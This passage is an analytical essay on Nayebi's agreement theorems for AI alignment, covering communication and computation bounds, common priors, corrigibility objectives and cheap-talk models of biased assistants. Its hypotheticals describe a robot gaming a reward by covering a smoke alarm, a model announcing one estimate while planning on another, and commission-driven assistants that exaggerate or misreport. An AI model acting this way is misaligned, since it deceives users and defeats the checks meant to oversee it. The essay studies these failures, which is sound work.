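The second term is the number of messages exchanged after the parties have a common prior. For parties arranged in a ring, Aaronson's multi-party theorem gives N³/(ε²δ²). To make every pair agree at once, Nayebi limits each pair's chance of failure to δ/N², which multiplies the count by N⁴ and raises the N³ factor to N⁷. Dividing δ among M objectives multiplies the count by M², and running the protocol separately for each objective multiplies it by another M.

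For one person and one agent with a single objective, and with ε and δ both 0.1, the second term is 1.28 million regardless of the number of states. The first term is 4D, which is 8 for the recipe and 16 for the custard. If the state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, the first term is about 4.2 million, and it doubles with each additional fact. Adding a third party multiplies the second term by about 17. The bound has the same form if the parties send only "high", "medium" or "low".

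### A disagreement without a surprise

The first term depends on the claim that parties who disagree will keep refining their partitions. In Nayebi's proof, messages travel around the network until each party's information has reached all the others. He argues that if any two parties disagree, at least one party must receive a "surprising" message along the way, which splits a group in that party's partition.

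If the parties share a prior and no announcement can surprise anyone, their estimates are already common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply without a shared prior. At this stage of the algorithm the parties are still looking for one, so the proof can't rely on the theorem.

The recipe shows that the claim can fail. This test is this text's own, not a published criticism. Suppose that the person and the robot know each other's priors and have no evidence about the recipe:

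1. She says 0.9. She would say so whether the recipe was good or bad, so the robot rules out nothing.
2. The robot says 0.1. It too would say the same in both states, so she rules out nothing.
3. A prior that explained both posteriors would have to give a good recipe a probability of 0.9 and also of 0.1. The test fails, and they return to step 1.

The human and the agent will make the same two announcements forever, and their estimates will stay 0.8 apart. If they hadn't known each other's priors, they would have learned only about each other from the first announcements, and both could have predicted every announcement after that.

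A better protocol wouldn't help. Neither party has any evidence about the recipe's quality, so any message they could send is equally likely whether the recipe is good or not. Parties who update only by Bayes' rule can't learn about the recipe from such messages.

Adding states wouldn't help either. Some of Nayebi's lower bounds on the communication that agreement requires apply only to objectives with more than two states, but his upper bound has no such condition. Two parties who have no evidence will repeat their first estimates even if there are a thousand states. Private evidence makes no difference if it has no bearing on the objective. She may know whether the post has come and the robot may know whether the bin is full, but neither fact will change what they say about the recipe.

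No assumption in the theorem and lemmas published at AAAI, or in the lemma's proof in the July 2025 appendix, excludes the recipe. In that proof, Nayebi (2025) counts the groups in the parties' partitions, and the proof requires three groups for two parties with two states. The person and the robot have only two, and no announcement creates a third. Nayebi assumes tight partitions only for one of the lower bounds.

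Adding tightness to the upper bound would exclude the recipe, but it would also make the search for a common prior unnecessary, since tight partitions guarantee one before anyone speaks. The argument could be repaired with the weaker assumption that whenever two parties still disagree by more than ε and no single prior fits their posteriors, some message must soon rule out a state for at least one party. Within the limit set by the first term, the parties would then either agree or find a common prior, from which Aaronson's protocol would bring them to agreement.

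Without such an assumption, the theorem fails for some rational parties with different priors. It still holds for those who have a common prior in Hellman and Samet's sense, and for those who reach one because their messages reveal enough evidence, like the pair making custard. No number of messages is enough for the pair with the recipe.

A trained model's estimate is arguably never a bare prior. The robot's 0.1 may reflect thousands of recipes in its training data, in which case the person learns something from hearing it. But how far she should revise her own estimate depends on how reliably she thinks training turns such data into good estimates. If she and the robot also start with different views about that reliability, they face the same problem again.

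### New evidence that both can see

The pair could settle their disagreement by baking the cake. Suppose an attempt succeeds 80% of the time with a good recipe and 20% of the time with a bad one. Her odds that the recipe is good start at 9 to 1, and the robot's start at 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies both parties' odds by four.

| Successful cakes | Her estimate | Robot's estimate | Difference |
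|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.640 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.877 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.966 | 0.034 |

After four cakes, their estimates are closer than any amount of talking could have made them. But her odds are still 81 times the robot's, as they were at the start, so no single prior can explain both posteriors. The test in step 3 would fail after any number of cakes, even when their estimates were almost equal, so the two can agree closely without a common prior.

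The calibration protocols of Collina and colleagues also rely on evidence from outside the conversation, because both parties learn the true outcome each day. A person and an agent with different priors may therefore do better to run a trial than to exchange more estimates, if the trial takes little effort and both can see its result.

Shared evidence works this well only if both interpret it the same way. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia discuss models in which rational parties move further apart after seeing the same evidence, because they have different background assumptions about how to weigh it. Suppose a neighbour bakes the four cakes and reports that all of them succeeded. If the robot thinks the neighbour is a prankster whose reports of success are four times as likely when the recipe is bad, its estimate falls from 0.1 to about 0.0004 while the human's rises to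 0.9996. Freeborn and colleagues argue that in such cases people must bring their background assumptions closer together before they can persuade each other. They report that 3,051 debates from the online forum r/ChangeMyView support the pattern their model predicts.

### What it means to adopt a prior

In step 4, the parties adopt a prior only after finding one that explains all their posteriors. Adopting it doesn't change a party's estimates or how it will respond to later evidence, because within each group of states that the party can't tell apart, the new prior gives the states the same relative probabilities as the party's own prior. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) likewise defines a prior by its relation to a party's posteriors. When there are finitely many states, its condition means that a prior is a weighted average of the posteriors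 the party might have.

Adopting the prior changes the meaning of δ. Suppose the robot has secretly tested the recipe and knows whether it is good, while the person still knows nothing. The only prior consistent with both sets of posteriors is the person's, which assigns probability 0.9 to a good recipe. If some protocol left them in disagreement only when the recipe was bad, the chance of failure would be 10% under the adopted prior but 90% under the robot's original one. A guarantee that they will probably agree may therefore be much weaker under the prior that a party gave up.

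When no common prior explains all the posteriors, as with the untested recipe, adopting one would mean changing a belief without evidence, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify. For example, if the person agreed to use 0.5, she would be willing to sell for 0.6 a ticket that pays 1 if the recipe is good, though she had just valued it at 0.9. The pair can't use prior distance to choose a prior either, since every compromise between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same total of 1.6.

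A person could still agree to act on 0.5 for one joint decision as a compromise, without believing it. Developers could go further with a model and retrain it until its estimates matched the human's. The two would then agree at once, but the model would have learned to copy her estimate and would have gained no information about the recipe. If the model had learned only to announce 0.9 and still planned as if the probability were 0.1, their announcements would match but the model would keep choosing a different cake.

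## How much communication and computation agreement takes

Nayebi's theorem in the previous section gives an upper bound, a number of messages that should be enough for agreement. A lower bound is a number that every protocol needs, at least on the hardest problems the bound covers. Nayebi concludes from his lower bounds that encoding all human values in an AI system is intractable. He also concludes that reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want, is inevitable in large state spaces.

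### The minimum for one person and one agent

With M objectives and N parties, Nayebi states that for some problems every protocol must exchange at least

Ω( MN² log(1/ε) )

bits. The Ω means that the true minimum is at least this expression times some constant. For one person, one agent and one objective, the minimum is proportional to log(1/ε), and a counting argument shows why.

Suppose the quality of a cake is the average of two scores from 0 to 1. The person knows the score for the ingredients, the robot knows the score for the oven, and every combination is equally likely. After they talk, each party estimates the quality by averaging its own score and its best guess at the other's. They want their estimates to be within ε of each other every time.

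1. Take all the combinations of scores that would lead to one particular conversation. Each party's messages depend only on its own score and on what it has heard, so any ingredient score that fits the conversation can occur with any oven score that fits it.
2. Hold the oven score fixed. The robot's estimate is then the same for all the ingredient scores that fit, while the person's estimate rises by half of any rise in her score. Her estimate can't be more than ε above or below the robot's, so her score can vary by at most 4ε.
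3. By the same reasoning, the oven score can vary by at most 4ε. One conversation therefore covers at most 16ε² of all the combinations.
4. The pair needs at least 1/(16ε²) different conversations to cover every combination, which takes at least 2 log₂(1/ε) − 4 bits.

For ε = 0.01 the minimum is 10 bits. The pair can come close if each party reports which of 50 equal ranges its score falls in. That takes six bits each, 12 in total, and leaves their estimates at most 0.01 apart. For ε = 0.001 the minimum is 16 bits and the same method takes 18, so making the agreement ten times as precise adds only six bits.

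If they have a thousand cakes to discuss, each with its own two scores, they need about a thousand times as many bits, which is why M appears in the bound. But the number of bits grows this way only when each objective depends on new information. If a second objective is the risk of disappointment, defined as one minus the quality of the first cake, they need no bits beyond the original 12.

### Why the N² step fails

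The appendix of Nayebi's July 2025 version extends the argument to more parties by using an objective that adds up one private number from each. It then counts the communication needed by each pair separately, treating the other parties' numbers as known. Ten parties form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parties.

The trouble with this count is that one message can serve many pairs. Suppose that each party's number lies between 0 and ½, as each party's contribution does in the cake example, and that one party acts as a hub:

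1. Every other party rounds its number to one of N/ε evenly spaced values and sends it to the hub, which takes about log₂(N/ε) bits.
2. The hub adds up the numbers. The rounding errors together come to at most ε/4.
3. The hub rounds the total, which adds an error of at most ε/4, and sends it to everyone in another log₂(N/ε) bits or so.

Each party now knows that the true total is within ε/2 of the number the hub announced. Every party's estimate must lie in that range whatever its prior, so any two estimates are within ε of each other. The whole exchange takes roughly 2N log₂(N/ε) bits. With ε = 0.01, and leaving aside the unknown constant in Nayebi's bound, the two expressions compare as follows:

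| Parties | N² log₂(1/ε) | Bits sent through the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 31 |
| 10 | 664 | 199 |
| 100 | 66,439 | 2,658 |
| 1,000 | 6,643,856 | 33,219 |

A smaller constant would shrink the middle column but wouldn't change how fast it grows, so once there are enough parties, the hub needs fewer bits than the claimed minimum. The framework doesn't rule out a hub, and Nayebi passes messages through a shared intermediary elsewhere in the same appendix.

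The objective in the proof also breaks the framework's rule that objectives take values from 0 to 1. The appendix gives objective number j a range that extends to Nj/2, which stays within the limit only for two parties and the first objective. Dividing the sum by a suitable number would fix this, but each party's contribution would then matter less, and the hub would need only about 2N log₂(1/ε) bits.

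If the parties share a prior, a different objective would not need N² bits. Aaronson proved that N such parties reach pairwise agreement after a number of messages proportional to Ng²/(δε)², where g is the largest number of steps between two parties in the network. Nayebi uses this theorem in his own upper bound. In a ring g grows with N, but with a hub it is always 2, so for fixed ε and δ the number of messages grows only in proportion to N. If the parties have different priors, some of them can't agree however many bits they exchange, as the untested cake recipe showed. Any lower bound is trivially true of such parties, so it can't show how the amount of communication grows when more people join.

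None of this affects one human and one agent. They form a single pair, and the minimum of about 2 log₂(1/ε) bits stands.

### The bound that grows with the number of states

The general bound does not depend on the number of states D or the prior distance ν. Nayebi gives two further bounds that include ν, each for a narrower class of protocols. The first covers protocols that leave the parties' beliefs fairly close together by the time they agree, and it replaces log(1/ε) with ν + log(1/ε). Since he assumes that ν is at most 1, this adds at most one bit to a quantity that is already at least one bit when ε is ½ or less, so the constant hidden in the Ω can absorb the difference.

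The other bound is much larger:

Ω( MN² [Dν + log(1/ε)] )

If the state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, D is about a million. With ν = 0.5, the Dν term is about 524,000 bits for each pair and each objective, though again the constant is unknown. Nayebi still presented this bound in his June 2026 talk. It matters to his argument because D also appears in his upper bound, so the two bounds together seem to show that the communication needed really does grow with the number of states.

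The person and the robot can tell each other everything they know about the state with far fewer bits. A knowledge partition of D states contains at most D groups, so each party can name the group it is in with about log₂ D bits, which is 20 bits here. In the custard example, the robot could have said that the fridge had milk. Once both have named their groups, they have the same evidence about the state. They may still disagree if that evidence leaves several states possible and their priors differ, but further messages about the same evidence wouldn't settle the disagreement.

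The larger bound doesn't contradict this, because it excludes such announcements. It covers only what Nayebi calls bounded-Bayes-factor protocols, in which a message of b bits can be at most βᵇ times as likely in one state as in another. With β = 3, a yes-or-no answer that is right three times in four is allowed, because "yes" is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false. The rule excludes a plain honest answer, because the message "the fridge has milk" is certain to be sent in some states and never sent in others. It also excludes the announcements in the dinner example, because they let each listener rule out some numbers of guests completely.

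Nayebi argues that the rule is realistic because people and machines usually change their beliefs gradually. That seems fair for opinions about whether a plan is wise, but it is less convincing for facts like the contents of a fridge, which people routinely accept after hearing them once.

The rule alone doesn't explain the factor D either. A party could answer 20 yes-or-no questions through the noisy channel just described, repeating each answer 53 times. If the listener goes by the majority each time, the chance of any mistake is below 1%. This takes 1,060 bits per party, about 500 times fewer than Dν.

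The factor D must therefore come from the other restrictions. The parties have to start with tight and connected partitions, build a common prior by satisfying a set of equalities from Hellman and Samet's work, and only then agree on the objective. Tightness guarantees that some common prior fits their posteriors before they exchange any messages. If the parties know each other's priors and partitions, each can calculate that common prior without communicating, and the number of messages that Aaronson's protocol then needs doesn't depend on D. The Dν term can therefore reflect necessary communication only when the parties have to learn each other's priors through messages. It doesn't show that agreement in general becomes harder in proportion to the number of states.

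### Agents with limited computing power

The bounds so far are on the number of bits exchanged and leave out the time spent computing. Nayebi also considers parties with limited computing power who can only evaluate an objective in a given state and draw random states from any party's prior. He sets the time each operation takes separately for humans and AI systems, because asking a person usually takes longer.

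Such a party can't calculate exactly what a message rules out, so it estimates this from samples. Suppose the person says "high". The robot draws, say, 100 possible states from her prior and works out what she would have said in each. If her message was itself a reply to the robot, then in each of those 100 cases she would have had to imagine 100 states of her own to interpret what the robot said. The samples form a tree, with one more layer for every message. After three messages the tree has a million (100³) branches, and after ten it has 10²⁰.

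Sampling errors can also lead the robot to discard the true state. If the person's estimate lies close to the line between "medium" and "high", a tiny error in the robot's simulation can change the word it expects to hear. The parties therefore add a little random noise to their estimates before choosing a message. The probability of each word then changes gradually with the estimate, so a small error has only a small effect. Nayebi uses noise from a triangular distribution, in which small deviations are more likely than large ones, and reports that uniform noise is not enough.

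With this method, the upper bound on the time to reach agreement is exponential in the number of states. Even if the parties share a prior, the bound is exponential in a quantity proportional to M²N⁷/(δε)².

Nayebi gives an example with one objective, two parties, a shared prior, and both ε and δ equal to ½. This standard is very loose, since the parties can differ by up to half of the entire scale, and by even more up to half of the time. He also requires the conversation to look almost like one between perfectly rational Bayesians, which means that no test of the transcript could distinguish the two by more than a set limit, here also ½. He calls parties who meet this condition "total Bayesian wannabes", extending an idea of the economist Robin Hanson.

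The formula then gives about 10^(10^13.28) sampling and evaluation steps, which is a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros. Nayebi puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 4.8 × 10⁷⁹. If the two parties don't have to resemble perfect Bayesians, his formula still gives about 10^36,864 steps. Two parties with unlimited computing power would need at most eight messages, by Aaronson's limit of 1/(δε²).

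The number is so large because it bounds the work of one method in every case that method might face, so it doesn't show that the task is hard. The formula gives the same 10^(10^13.28) for the person and the robot who were expecting between one and nine guests, even though they agreed by this standard before anyone spoke, since their estimates never differed by more than ⅓ for any number of guests. An earlier version of the paper said agreement would take "at least" this many steps, but Nayebi dropped those words in the AAAI version.

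Other methods can take far less work. For example, the calibration protocols of Collina and colleagues run efficiently because the parties learn from past outcomes instead of simulating each other's reasoning. Showing that limited parties can't agree in a practical amount of time would require a lower bound that covers every method, including these.

### Rare states

Nayebi proves one lower bound for limited parties, but it applies only to protocols that use sampling trees. For any such protocol, he constructs an objective and two parties with a prior distance of at least ν who must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. If ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, the number of samples grows exponentially.

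The construction relies on the fact that random sampling rarely finds a rare state. Suppose the person thinks a tea towel will never end up on a lit hob, the robot gives this a probability of one in a million, and they agree about everything else. Their prior distance is then two in a million, because the robot must also assign one in a million less in total to the other states. Even a million random draws from the robot's prior would have only about a 63% chance of including a tea towel on the hob.

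But these two hardly disagree about the expected value of any objective. If an objective runs from 0 to 1, changing one state's probability by one in a million changes the expected value by at most one in a million. In general, two priors at distance ν give expected values at most ν/2 apart. So if neither party has private evidence and ε is at least ν/2, they already agree and need no samples.

The proof avoids this by making the tolerance ε shrink with the prior distance ν. In the appendix, Nayebi sets ε to ν/8. For the tea towel, the parties would have to agree to within one part in four million. With 20 states and ν = e⁻²⁰, the method needs hundreds of millions of samples, but only because ε is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The published statement of the result doesn't mention this choice. If ε stays at 0.01 while ν shrinks, the parties start in agreement and the exponential requirement disappears.

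Even if agreement doesn't take too long, it may not ensure safety, because a person and a robot can easily agree on an average while disagreeing widely about how likely a disaster is. Suppose a house fire has a value of 0 and a perfect dinner a value of 1. The two can agree to within 0.01 on a plan's expected value even if one thinks a fire is a thousand times as likely as the other does.

### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

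Nayebi concludes from this result that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" for limited agents in large state spaces, because finite sampling covers rare, high-loss states poorly. He adds that the Dν bound extends the conclusion to unlimited agents who exchange finite messages and update gradually.

Poor coverage is a plausible cause of reward hacking, but the theorems don't model an agent that chooses actions to raise a score. Reward hacking requires a score that is wrong in some unchecked state, and an agent that can reach that state and gain from doing so. A robot that never learns that a fire is possible may be dangerous, but it isn't exploiting an error in the score. The proof also constructs one difficult case for each sampling protocol, so it shows that no protocol of this kind is safe from every rare state, but not that every large task contains a flaw that an agent will find.

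In one respect the danger may be greater than the theorem suggests. The bound uses probabilities from the parties' priors, but an agent's actions can make a rare state common. Suppose a kitchen robot earns points whenever the smoke alarm is silent. If it acted at random, it would almost never drape a towel over the alarm, so a sample of a million random situations might not include a covered alarm. But a robot trained to earn points might cover the alarm every day. An error that changes the expected score under the prior by less than one millionth could then determine what the robot does.

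Nayebi proposes concentrating on the parts of the state space where mistakes would do the most harm. He suggests searching for dangerous cases deliberately instead of sampling at random, and giving each group of such cases its own ε and δ. This would help with both problems. A tester who starts a simulation with the towel already on the hob sees the rare state on the first attempt. A separate tolerance for kitchen fires would also keep a disagreement about them from being hidden among ordinary dinners. But the remedy works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and a tester might overlook the trick with the smoke alarm.

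### How many values are too many

Nayebi's first conclusion, which he presents as a "No-Free-Lunch" principle, is that trying to encode all human values brings an overhead that no amount of computing power or rationality can remove. The overhead is certainly above zero, but whether it is intractable depends on how many separate values there are, which the theorem does not establish.

For one human and one agent, the communication required grows only in proportion to M. At 12 bits per objective, a million unrelated objectives would take 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. But people supply bits much more slowly than computers, and half of these would have to come from the person. Each time she says which of two answers she prefers, she gives at most one bit. If she made a comparison every ten seconds for eight hours a day, she would need almost six years.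 That is too much to ask of one user but feasible for a large team of raters, if they all want the same things.

Nayebi derives an exponential communication requirement from a case with about as many objectives as states. With 300 yes-or-no facts, there would be about 2³⁰⁰ objectives, more than the number of atoms in the universe. But if all these objectives depend on the same 300 facts, each party can report everything it knows about those facts in at most 300 bits, and that report covers every objective. The amount of communication becomes exponential only if each objective depends on separate private information, and no person could hold that many independent opinions.

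So the bound supports a modest version of the conclusion, that each independent thing an agent has to learn from a person takes some communication, and better reasoning can't replace information the agent doesn't have. Nayebi's advice to use fewer objectives, or to combine those that depend on the same facts, follows from this even if the full list would be long but possible to communicate.

In an online discussion of these results, a reader argued that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, could supply most of the bits with little effort. Even if human values are large and complicated, the reader suggested, a model might be able to deduce nearly all of them from its training data. People would then only have to send a short pointer to the part of its knowledge it should use.

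Nayebi replied that this doesn't avoid the lower bound. A pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and building it requires resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bits have to be supplied either way. The reader accepted this but answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. By the reader's estimate, 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) come to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

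Both are right, but about different quantities. An agent needs the same total amount of information even if some of it comes from text. But the bound counts what the parties must exchange when neither can predict the other's private information. If the robot had already learned from cookery forums that the person's ingredient score was between 0.60 and 0.62, she wouldn't need to send her six bits. On that point the reader's objection weakens the practical conclusion, since 12 million bits are only about a hundred-millionth of 10¹⁵.

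A large training set may still lack the right bits, though. Text records what people do and say, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour fits any set of preferences unless we add assumptions about how people make decisions. The pointer would have to supply those assumptions. It might be short, but people would still have to find it and check that it points to what they want rather than, for instance, what they usually say they want.

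### A small set of objectives

Nayebi leaves open which small sets of objectives would make an agent safe with high probability, but he refers to his own follow-up paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for one candidate. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. The proposal divides this into four objectives and puts the agent's task last:

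1. Defer to the human, by waiting for her approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that can't be undone.
5. Do the task well.

The order is lexicographic, meaning no gain on a later objective can make up for a loss on an earlier one. Ordinary RLHF instead combines the objectives into a single score, so an agent may give up a little safety if it gains enough on the task.

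The proposal builds on the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues. In their file-deletion example, an agent that puts deference first would always wait, which keeps the human in control but lowers the pair's average payoff by 0.75 compared with the best plan.

Another reader in the same discussion raised a known difficulty with strict priorities. An agent that maximises expected value and can always make its first objective slightly more secure will never get to the second. A robot might spend all day making sure it had understood her approval and never start dinner. Nayebi answered that his first four objectives are tests of a single step and don't depend on predictions about the distant future. Waiting satisfies the first one completely, so there is nothing left to improve. The reader accepted this for the formal model but thought the hard part would be building an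 actual AI that looked only one step ahead for these objectives.

The list keeps M at five but doesn't reduce the number of states. When a third reader asked whether the list should also forbid killing everyone, Nayebi said that the fourth objective already covers this, because killing everyone would close off so many future options. An agent that follows the fourth objective therefore has to recognise which actions would close off important options in every situation it might meet, including rare ones. Nayebi again suggests training and testing these objectives most carefully in situations where a mistake would be dangerous, which requires someone to know which situations those are.

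## Why agreement can be reached while the goals still differ

A person and an agent can agree and still get a poor result. They may agree before either has used what the other knows, or agree about the facts but want different things.

### Agreement without information

Suppose a coffee machine is equally likely to take round or flat filters. The robot can see the machine. The person is at the shop and has picked up one of the two kinds at random. Both want to estimate the probability that she has the wrong kind.

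Both put the probability at ½. She would say ½ whichever packet she was holding, so the robot learns nothing from her announcement, and she learns nothing from the robot's. Their estimates are common knowledge and equal, in line with Aumann's theorem, and they meet Nayebi's criterion for every ε and δ before anyone speaks. Yet their combined information determines the answer. If she said "round" and the robot replied "wrong kind", those two bits would make both of them certain.

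*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives this example in abstract form. Each party holds one fair random bit, and the objective is whether the bits differ. In the paper, an estimate is accurate if it is close to the one the parties would make with all their evidence combined.

Whether agreement is accurate depends on how the two parties' evidence combines. The value of a piece of evidence is how much it lowers the average squared error of the best estimate. In the filter example, an estimate of ½ is always wrong by ½, so its squared error is ¼. Someone who learns only which packet she has still has an error of ¼, but someone who already knows the machine lowers her error to 0 by learning the packet. The table compares this with two other cases.

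| Question | Value of her evidence alone | Value of her evidence to someone who has the robot's |
|---|---|---|
| Are the filters the wrong kind? | 0 | 1/4 |
| The same, but both have read a label that gives the answer | 1/4 | 0 |
| Is there milk in the shop or the fridge? (each has an even chance) | 1/16 | 1/8 |

Evidence is a substitute if it is worth no more to someone who already has the other party's evidence than to someone who doesn't, as with the label. Frongillo and colleagues require this to hold at the start and however a conversation could narrow the possibilities. They proved that, under this condition, any conversation that brings the parties close to agreement also brings them close to the best estimate their combined evidence allows.

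The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The milk example violates it, but announcing estimates still works there, as it did for the pair making custard.

Bedaywi and colleagues compare two other conditions from the literature. The first requires the parties' evidence to be independent once the state is fixed, like readings from two thermometers with unrelated errors. The second, weak learnability, is the least demanding of the three. It requires that whenever the best fixed choice can be improved on, at least one party can do better using only its own evidence. The filter example doesn't meet this condition either, because neither party alone can do better than guessing.

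### What an uninformed agreement is worth

In August 2026, Bedaywi and colleagues showed that such an agreement can have little value. In their model, two parties name the action they think best, a third party with no evidence carries it out, and all three receive the same reward.

Suppose two parties each draw a random number from 0 to 15, and a third has to name the sum, counting from 0 again after 15. A correct answer earns about 1, and very slightly more if the sum is 0. Each of the two knows only its own number, so all 16 sums seem equally likely to it. Both therefore name 0 immediately and have no reason to change their minds. They are right one time in 16. If each had reported its number, which takes four bits, the third party could always have given the right answer.

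| Numbers each party could hold | Bits needed to be right every time | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 8 | 1/16 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 1/1,024 |

With two numbers, this is the same as the filter problem. In general, if good play requires C bits, the value of agreement may be no more than 2^(−C/2), so every two extra bits can halve it. The problem is worse with more parties. If three parties each hold one of 16 numbers and the answer consists of two sums, good play takes 12 bits and agreement gives the right answer one time in 256.

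Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement lasting when further announcements could never change anyone's answer. They also proved that if rewards can't be negative, lasting agreement earns at least 2^(−C/2) times what the C bits could have earned. But it can take a long time to reach. For example, two parties might each hold a number from 1 to 100 and have to decide whether their numbers are equal. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and each equal pair is one and a half times as likely as each neighbouring pair.

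If both hold 50, each thinks the chance that the numbers are equal is 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, so both say "different". Only a party with 1 or 100 would have said "equal", so their answers rule out only those two numbers. In the next round, only a party with 2 or 99 would say "equal", and so on. They agree on the wrong answer 49 times before both change to "equal". If each had said whether its number was odd or even, they would have known at once.

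The number of messages a person and an agent need to reach agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well they have combined what they know. A user who wants to combine her evidence with the agent's should ask for the facts behind its estimate, even when that estimate matches her own.

### Agreement about facts and conflict over values

Pooling all the evidence wouldn't settle a conflict of values between a person and an agent, because the agreement theorems apply to parties who estimate the same quantity. In Aumann's proof, the person's estimates and the agent's must match because both average out to the probability of the same event. If the person instead announced how much a plan was worth to her, and the agent announced how much it was worth to itself, the averages would describe different quantities, and the proof wouldn't require them to match.

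Suppose a shopping assistant earns a commission on an expensive brand of coffee. Buying it is worth 0.2 to the person and 0.9 to the assistant. If each reports only their own valuation, they can share every fact about the coffee and still never agree on a number. If they instead treat the two valuations as separate objectives and each estimate both, they would agree on both numbers. This meets Nayebi's criterion for two objectives but leaves them in conflict over what to buy.

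A designer can bring the person's preferences into the framework by making them part of the state, much as CIRL does with θ. A state then includes the facts about the world and what she wants, and the objective is the value of a plan to her. Suppose she is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the tea leaves are equally likely to be fresh or stale. Serving tea is worth 1 if she wants tea and the leaves are fresh, and 0 otherwise. Only she knows what she wants, and only the robot has looked at the leaves.

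1. She wants tea, so she says ½.
2. If she had wanted coffee, she would have said 0. The robot now knows that she wants tea.
3. The leaves are fresh, so the robot says 1, and she learns that they are.

In the exchange, the robot has learned what the person prefers, and she has learned a fact. The robot can now predict exactly how much she would value a cup of tea, but whether it makes one depends on its own payoff, which the exchange hasn't changed. CIRL avoids this problem by assuming from the start that the robot's payoff is her reward. The assistant with the commission could still recommend the expensive coffee after going through the same three steps and learning exactly how little she would enjoy it.

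The assistant might also announce a false estimate. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that agreement protocols, including Nayebi's, are designed for cooperative agents that report their true beliefs in every round. A theory of agents with other aims has to predict what they would choose to report.

### Why a biased agent sends vague messages

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects both of them. Economists call this cheap talk, because the choice of message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff.

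Suppose a household assistant knows how much coffee a person will need next month. The amount, m, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 kg. She wants to order exactly m, but the assistant wants her to order 0.1 kg more. Each party's loss is the squared difference between the order and the amount that party prefers.

Exact reports don't work because the assistant would inflate them. If the human believed the reports, the assistant would add 0.1 to the true figure. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would add 0.2.

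Two vague messages do work. Say that the assistant reports "low" when m is below some cut-off c and "high" when it is above:

1. After "low", m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to c, so her best order is c/2. After "high", it is (1 + c)/2.
2. When m is exactly c, the assistant must be indifferent between the messages. The order it would like, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two orders, at ¼ + c/2.
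3. Solving c + 0.1 = ¼ + c/2 gives c = 0.3.

She orders 0.15 kg after "low" and 0.65 kg after "high". If she needs 0.25 kg, the assistant would like her to order 0.35 kg. An order of 0.65 kg is further from that than an order of 0.15 kg, so the assistant truthfully says "low". It is honest because the messages are too vague to allow a small exaggeration.

With a bias of b, the cut-off is ½ − 2b, so two messages work only if b is below ¼. Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) derive the general rule for this example. Each range of amounts differs in width from the next by 4b, which limits how many ranges fit between 0 and 1.

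| Assistant's bias | Most messages possible | Her typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0 g |
| 10 g | 7 | 57 g |
| 50 g | 3 | 126 g |
| 100 g | 2 | 176 g |
| 250 g or more | 1 | 289 g |

With only one message, she learns nothing. Even a bias of 10 grams leads to a typical error almost six times as large, because the assistant can't credibly report small differences.

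Vagueness hurts the assistant as well. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 when it uses two messages, but would be only 0.01 if she knew m and ordered exactly that. However, she has no reason to believe a promise of exact reports. Unlike in the earlier examples, where agents hide evidence despite sharing the person's payoff, only the difference in aims prevents full disclosure here.

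Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in such communication always reveals only the range in which the true value lies. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a corrected proof.

The sender and receiver also face the coordination problem again. Dean notes that the words are pure conventions, and that the names of football teams would work just as well. There is always an equilibrium in which the sender chooses messages at random and the receiver ignores them. Sobel and Crawford found that, under further assumptions, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, but the parties still have to coordinate on it.

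### Competition between misaligned agents

A person who can't trust one biased agent may do better by consulting several with different biases. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from competing drug companies. Each adviser wants the patient to recover but also favours its own company's drug.

Suppose two drugs, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one for this patient. The better drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the other 0.4. Company A's adviser values the outcome as the doctor does, but adds 0.2 if she prescribes A and subtracts 0.2 if she prescribes B. Company B's adviser does the reverse. Both advisers know which drug is better, and the doctor would prescribe A if she learned nothing.

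| | Doctor | Company A's adviser | Company B's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns nothing and prescribes A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| She learns which drug is better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Company A's adviser wants to keep her uninformed, but company B's adviser gains 0.3 by telling her the truth. The advisers' biases cancel out, so the average of their payoffs always equals hers. Whenever she gets less than 0.6 on average, at least one adviser also gets less than 0.6 and can do better by revealing the evidence.

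The general condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, lies within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state. The weights can't be negative, so this is stricter than requiring her utility to lie in the linear span of theirs. The span allows negative weights, so an AI that wanted the exact opposite of everything she wants would meet that looser requirement.

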